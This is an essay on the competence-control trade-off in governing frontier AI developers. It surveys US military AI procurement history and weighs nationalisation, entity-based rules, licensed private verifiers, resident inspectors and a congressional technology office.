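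Silicon Valley Bank's failure raises the question of what should happen after a tester reports a problem with an AI model. Each serious finding could come with a deadline for an official to act or explain in writing why not. Since 1991, American banking law has similarly required regulators to restrict a bank when its capital, which absorbs its losses, falls below set levels. But Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital never fell that low before the run, because the rules let it leave out most of the losses on its bonds. A rule that forces officials to act on an AI model would have the same weakness if it depended on a single test score.

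## Does tighter control cost the expertise it depends on?

Deadlines, inspections and penalties would give officials more control over developers, but they might also make developers worse at the work governments want from them. A researcher who has to clear every experiment with an inspector will run fewer experiments and may take a job elsewhere.

### The governor's dilemma

In *Competence versus Control* (2020), Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl called this problem the governor's dilemma. A "governor" is anyone who governs through someone else, whom they call an intermediary. Governors want competent intermediaries, but they face a competence-control trade-off because competent intermediaries are hard to control and tight control makes intermediaries less competent.

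Principal-agent theory mostly concerns what an agent can hide. In the governor's dilemma, even a governor who could see everything might struggle to control a competent intermediary, because the intermediary can withhold its help. Feaver recognized that officials may hesitate to punish generals, but he attributed this mainly to the generals' popularity and moral standing, not their skill.

Suppose a developer's model is worth $100 million a year to a government agency, and the best rival model at the same price is worth $60 million. Losing the developer would cost the agency $40 million a year, so it has reason to put up with any misconduct that costs it less than that. If the developer improves its model until it is worth $130 million, the agency has reason to put up with $70 million of misconduct. The developer has hidden nothing, but it has gained power by getting better at its job. (The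 numbers are invented.)

The agency can also reduce that power without making the developer less skilled. If it helped the rival raise its model's value from $60 million to $90 million a year, losing the original developer would cost the agency only $10 million a year. The Pentagon had a similar advantage in its dispute with Anthropic because it had other suppliers.

Control can also reduce competence. Rittberger, Ruffing and colleagues (2024), in *The competence‐control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies*, explain that staff who expect politicians to impose their own answers have less reason to become experts and tend to wait for instructions. Principal-agent theory usually treats an agent's competence and a principal's control as unrelated.

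### Thirty years of military AI

Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, use this theory to explain how the US government has tried to control the private experts behind autonomous weapons. They distinguish four modes of control and expect a government to choose among them based on how fast the technology is changing and how intense the government's rivalry with other powers is. Fast change makes officials less able to keep up with companies, so officials leave the companies alone. Strong rivalry makes officials less tolerant of companies' independence and more willing to spend money.

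| Mode | What the government does | Technological change | Geopolitical rivalry | When the US mainly used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative capacity-building | Pools its own staff and money with companies' | Moderate | Moderate | 1990s |
| Soft regulation | Encourages voluntary codes and attaches few conditions to contracts | Strong | Moderate | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Centralised capacity-building | Builds its own expertise so that it can do without companies | Moderate | Strong | Mid to late 2010s |
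| Hard regulation | Sets binding rules, checks compliance and punishes violations | Strong | Strong | Early 2020s |

In the 1990s the United States spent about 13 times as much on defense as China. AI was coming out of a long slump, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, worked on it with universities and companies, but the results were mixed. DARPA's ten-year Strategic Computing Initiative ended in 1993 without producing the general AI it had aimed for.

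AI patents nearly tripled worldwide between 2000 and 2010, and companies took the lead. The Pentagon largely let them set their own rules. The Army treated Boeing almost as a partner in Future Combat Systems, a plan for networks of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. It then struggled to oversee a company with more skilled staff than it had, and eventually cancelled the programme.

The United States outspent China seven to one in 2010 but only 3.7 to one by 2015, and officials feared another Sputnik. The Pentagon put more research money into its own agencies, and in 2018 it opened a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to coordinate its AI work. This attempt to build expertise inside the government disappointed its supporters. Staff lacked expertise and resisted change, the new offices had unclear mandates, and companies were better at attracting talent. The Navy changed the requirements for a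 planned carrier-based combat drone several times and ended up with a refueling drone.

In the early 2020s the US government turned to companies for expertise again but added more rules. AI patents rose by 62.7% from 2021 to 2022. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, over the objections of American chipmakers, and the Pentagon drew up a list of approved drones.

Party politics doesn't explain these changes well. Soft regulation suited George W. Bush's Republicans, but Barack Obama kept it for his first term. The move to build expertise inside the government began in Obama's second term and peaked under Donald Trump, whose party usually prefers markets.

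The evidence is weakest for the late 2010s. Johansen and Kruck call technological change in those years moderate, partly because patents levelled off. But DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and OpenAI calculated in 2018 that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Johansen and Kruck cite the same rate for the early 2020s as a sign of fast change. If change was already fast in the late 2010s, their theory predicts hard regulation then too, but the Pentagon chose something else.

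The theory also has a mixed record for 2026, when both pressures were strong. The government used hard regulation in its June export order and in labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But in September it settled for a voluntary accord, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Johansen and Kruck wrote only about military AI, where their prediction does better. They also predict that every mode will disappoint people and lead to another reform. That fits the history, but it's hard to test because some people are always dissatisfied with how the Pentagon buys technology.

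### Can better design ease the trade-off?

Rittberger and colleagues think the dilemma is less severe than it looks, because an agency can be independent in two ways. Politicians may find it hard to choose or remove its leaders, which encourages the leaders and their staff to build expertise. Or the agency may be free to set its own priorities and make its own decisions. Legislators can allow one kind of independence and restrict the other.

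The European Medicines Agency and the EU's cybersecurity center, for example, are equally independent overall, but in different ways. The medicines agency has a lot of freedom to run its own affairs, but politicians have tighter control over the people who run it. Staff at the cybersecurity center are fairly independent but have little say over what the center does.

The study scored all 38 EU agencies on 24 items from their founding laws, such as how politicians choose an agency's head and whether anyone can overrule its decisions. The seven agencies that authorize products had considerable freedom to make decisions, but their leaders were the least independent on average. The study attributes this to legislators wanting some control over the people who decide, because refusing to authorize a product hurts a particular company or country. Most of the 11 agencies that only provide information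 had more independence in their leadership than in setting their priorities.

This shows that legislators design agencies as if they could ease the trade-off, but not whether they succeed, because the study measured formal rules rather than the agencies' competence. The medicines agency must also rely on experts whom national authorities nominate, so control may still weaken its expertise to some extent.

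CAISSI resembles an information agency because it tests models but can't block them. Under the European pattern, politicians would choose which risks it studied, and a director they couldn't easily remove would decide what the tests showed. Instead, CAISSI reports informally to the White House, which gives politicians influence over the findings, the part of the work where the experts' independence matters most.

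### Owning the developers, or steering them

Six proposals for AI developers would put the expertise in different places.

| Proposal | Closest mode | Who would hold the expertise | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation | Centralised capacity-building | The government | Little from the project's managers, but perhaps a lot from Congress and the public |
| Soft nationalisation | Mostly hard regulation | Developers | Anything that no particular power covers |
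| Rules for companies instead of models | Hard or soft regulation, depending on the duties | Developers | Problems that officials can't recognize in a company's procedures |
| Licensed private verifiers | Soft regulation if voluntary, hard if compulsory | Developers and verifiers | Problems that a verifier would rather not find |
| Resident inspectors | Hard regulation | Developers, and a few government engineers | Work that staff keep away from the inspectors |
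| Technical staff for Congress | Centralised capacity-building, on a small scale | Developers and Congress | Anything Congress doesn't ask for or can't obtain |

Governments have barely tried these controls on frontier developers, so claims about their effect on research speed and recruitment are predictions. Slower research isn't always a drawback. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to slow their development, and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. A rule that slowed every company equally might give cautious developers a slowdown they want but can't bring about alone.

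Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would eventually run a national project to build the most powerful AI. Such a project could pool computing power now divided among rivals, and it would end the race among American developers. But it would probably slow research at first, because many researchers would leave. Federal salaries are far below what developers pay. Secret work also normally requires a security clearance, which is generally open only to US citizens, and many of the researchers aren't. The Manhattan Project did recruit many of the world's best physicists, including refugees from Europe, but it did so during a war and didn't have to compete with companies offering them millions.

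The Pentagon's experience in the late 2010s suggests that the government would struggle to build this expertise from scratch. Naval Reactors did build it, but that took decades and covered one technology. Buying the developers would be quicker but very expensive, because the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes.

Some researchers therefore expect "soft nationalisation", in which the government gradually gains more power over the companies but leaves them in private hands. The government might require reports on large training runs, restrict who can buy a model, put officials on company boards, or require a license for the biggest training runs. The researchers were predicting what the United States would do, not recommending it, and the June export order and the settlement that ended it partly support the prediction.

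Any one of these powers might do little damage to expertise, but nobody is responsible for their combined effect. If Commerce controls exports, the Pentagon sets contract terms and a third agency licenses training, each may make reasonable requests, but the company's engineers may end up spending half their time answering them. Powers meant to be temporary can also last. The government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac during the 2008 financial crisis and still had it more than 15 years later.

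### Rules for companies instead of models

Officials who know little about AI need rules they can apply without much expertise. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, think this is one reason to regulate companies. Their *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a law that covers any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, which an accountant could check.

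They contrast this with SB 1047, a California bill vetoed by the governor in September 2024, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations. The same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that threshold. It beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, partly because it spent more time working on each question. Even counting the operations is hard. It is unclear whether to include operations wasted when a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, or those another model used to produce the training data.

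A law could instead apply to models with dangerous abilities. But then developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities, and officials depend on developers to find them. Rules for companies can also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a foreign government stealing a valuable training method.

Ball and Ramakrishnan predict that officials would have to update a spending threshold less often than a technical one, which seems right. Small companies would be exempt, so the law shouldn't affect their research or hiring much. Its effect on large ones would depend on its requirements, which Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open. A company that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model could stay below the $1 billion threshold and so be exempt.

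The bigger problem is that officials can use spending only to identify which companies to watch. They still have to judge whether a developer guards its secrets well or monitors its models properly, and that takes as much expertise as before. Banking, one of the main precedents cited for this approach, is only partly encouraging. The Federal Reserve supervised the whole of Silicon Valley Bank, not just particular products, and still acted too late.

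### Verifiers that developers would pay

If the government can't hire enough experts, it could license private organizations to do the checking. Under law professor Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets", developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators, which the government would license and hold to its safety standards. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. Developers that joined would get protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

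Ball wrote this while a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that has turned the idea into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* emphasizes that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be three separate bodies. Private verifiers could probably pay engineers more than the government does and update their tests faster. If so, they would delay developers less than a slow public agency would, though they would also compete with developers for staff.

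The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the Institute for Law and AI, objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, so a strict verifier might lose customers to a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks selling mortgage investments chose and paid the agencies, which gave top ratings to investments that later collapsed. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against verifiers competing to be lenient. But if the safeguard is revoking a bad verifier's license, someone in government needs enough expertise to recognize a bad verifier.

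An experiment in India suggests that changing who pays auditors can make their reports much more accurate. Factories in Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and other economists randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI risk is much harder to measure than factory pollution, so repeat tests might catch fewer false reports. Even so, assigning verifiers at random would take no expertise away from developers, and it would remove the verifiers' most obvious reason to be lenient.

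AI Frontiers prefers requiring developers to buy liability insurance, because insurers lose their own money when they misjudge a risk. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks insurers could push developers to accept independent audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). He founded a nonprofit to promote such audits, and one of its funders is the AI Underwriting Company. Insurance seems promising for ordinary harms, but an insurer can't lose more than it has. If a $50 billion disaster would bankrupt it, it has little reason to charge more for the risk of a $500 billion disaster.

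Connecticut has gone further than any other state, with a law that lets it approve up to five verifiers in a pilot scheme. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. A California bill that offered developers a legal shield failed this session.

The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with support from both parties. The bill would also impose duties on developers according to their size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it grew out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. A month after the bill was introduced, Representative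 Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was still pushing for a committee to take it up, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). He wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI supports compulsory audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, which suggests it doesn't expect them to slow it down much, or expects them to slow its rivals too.

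### Inspectors inside the company

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear power plant and limits how long they stay at one site so that they don't get too close to the staff. A similar system for AI would provide the government with engineers who see the work every day and keep learning from it, which is hard for an official who only reads reports.

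The inspection team needn't be large. Even at $500,000 each, three inspectors at each of the four American developers Fried names would cost $6 million a year in salaries, though Congress would probably have to exempt them from federal pay limits. Inspectors who only watched and asked questions would probably slow research very little, but if they had to approve each experiment, they could slow it a great deal. Developers would also try to hire them. Barring inspectors from joining a developer for several years after they leave would protect their independence, but fewer good engineers would apply.

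Inspectors on site can still miss or misunderstand what matters. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, where resident inspectors had worked for years, discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. Dozens of federal examiners were assigned to JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in London lost more than $6 billion, and a Senate investigation found that the bank had kept important information from its regulator. An AI developer could also hide things, by holding a discussion elsewhere or running an experiment on computers the inspectors didn't know about. But this would at least require several people to deceive the inspectors deliberately, and any of them might talk. On-site inspection is a better safeguard than Boeing's arrangement, in which employees acting for the FAA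 depended on the company for their pay.

### Experts for Congress

Congress used to have its own technical experts. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 because it relied too heavily on the executive branch for advice about technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, appointed the director, and congressional committees requested most of the studies. The staff and their outside advisers decided what the evidence showed. European information agencies work in much the same way, with politicians choosing the questions and experts answering them.

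The office could contradict the government's own experts. In 1983 Ronald Reagan called for a defense that would make nuclear missiles useless. The next year Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, concluded in a paper for the office that a nearly perfect defense was too unlikely to base policy on. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, but the office had outside experts review it and stood by it.

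A new office could help Congress write better AI laws and question developers who testify. It would probably have almost no effect on developers' research speed, since it would have no power over them, and it would need too few people to hurt their recruitment much. But it couldn't inspect companies, so developers could still hide nearly everything they hide now unless committees were willing to subpoena documents for it.

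Speed would be a problem too. The old office produced about 750 studies, but major ones often took a year or two, and a report on AI models would be out of date by then. Republicans defunded the office in 1995, soon after winning both chambers of Congress. Some thought it was too slow, and some thought it favored Democrats. Its budget was about $22 million a year, more than twice what CAISI gets today, even without adjusting for inflation. Since 2019, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has had a science and technology team that does some of the same work.

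Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could revive the office just by funding it, though Trump would have to sign the spending bill.
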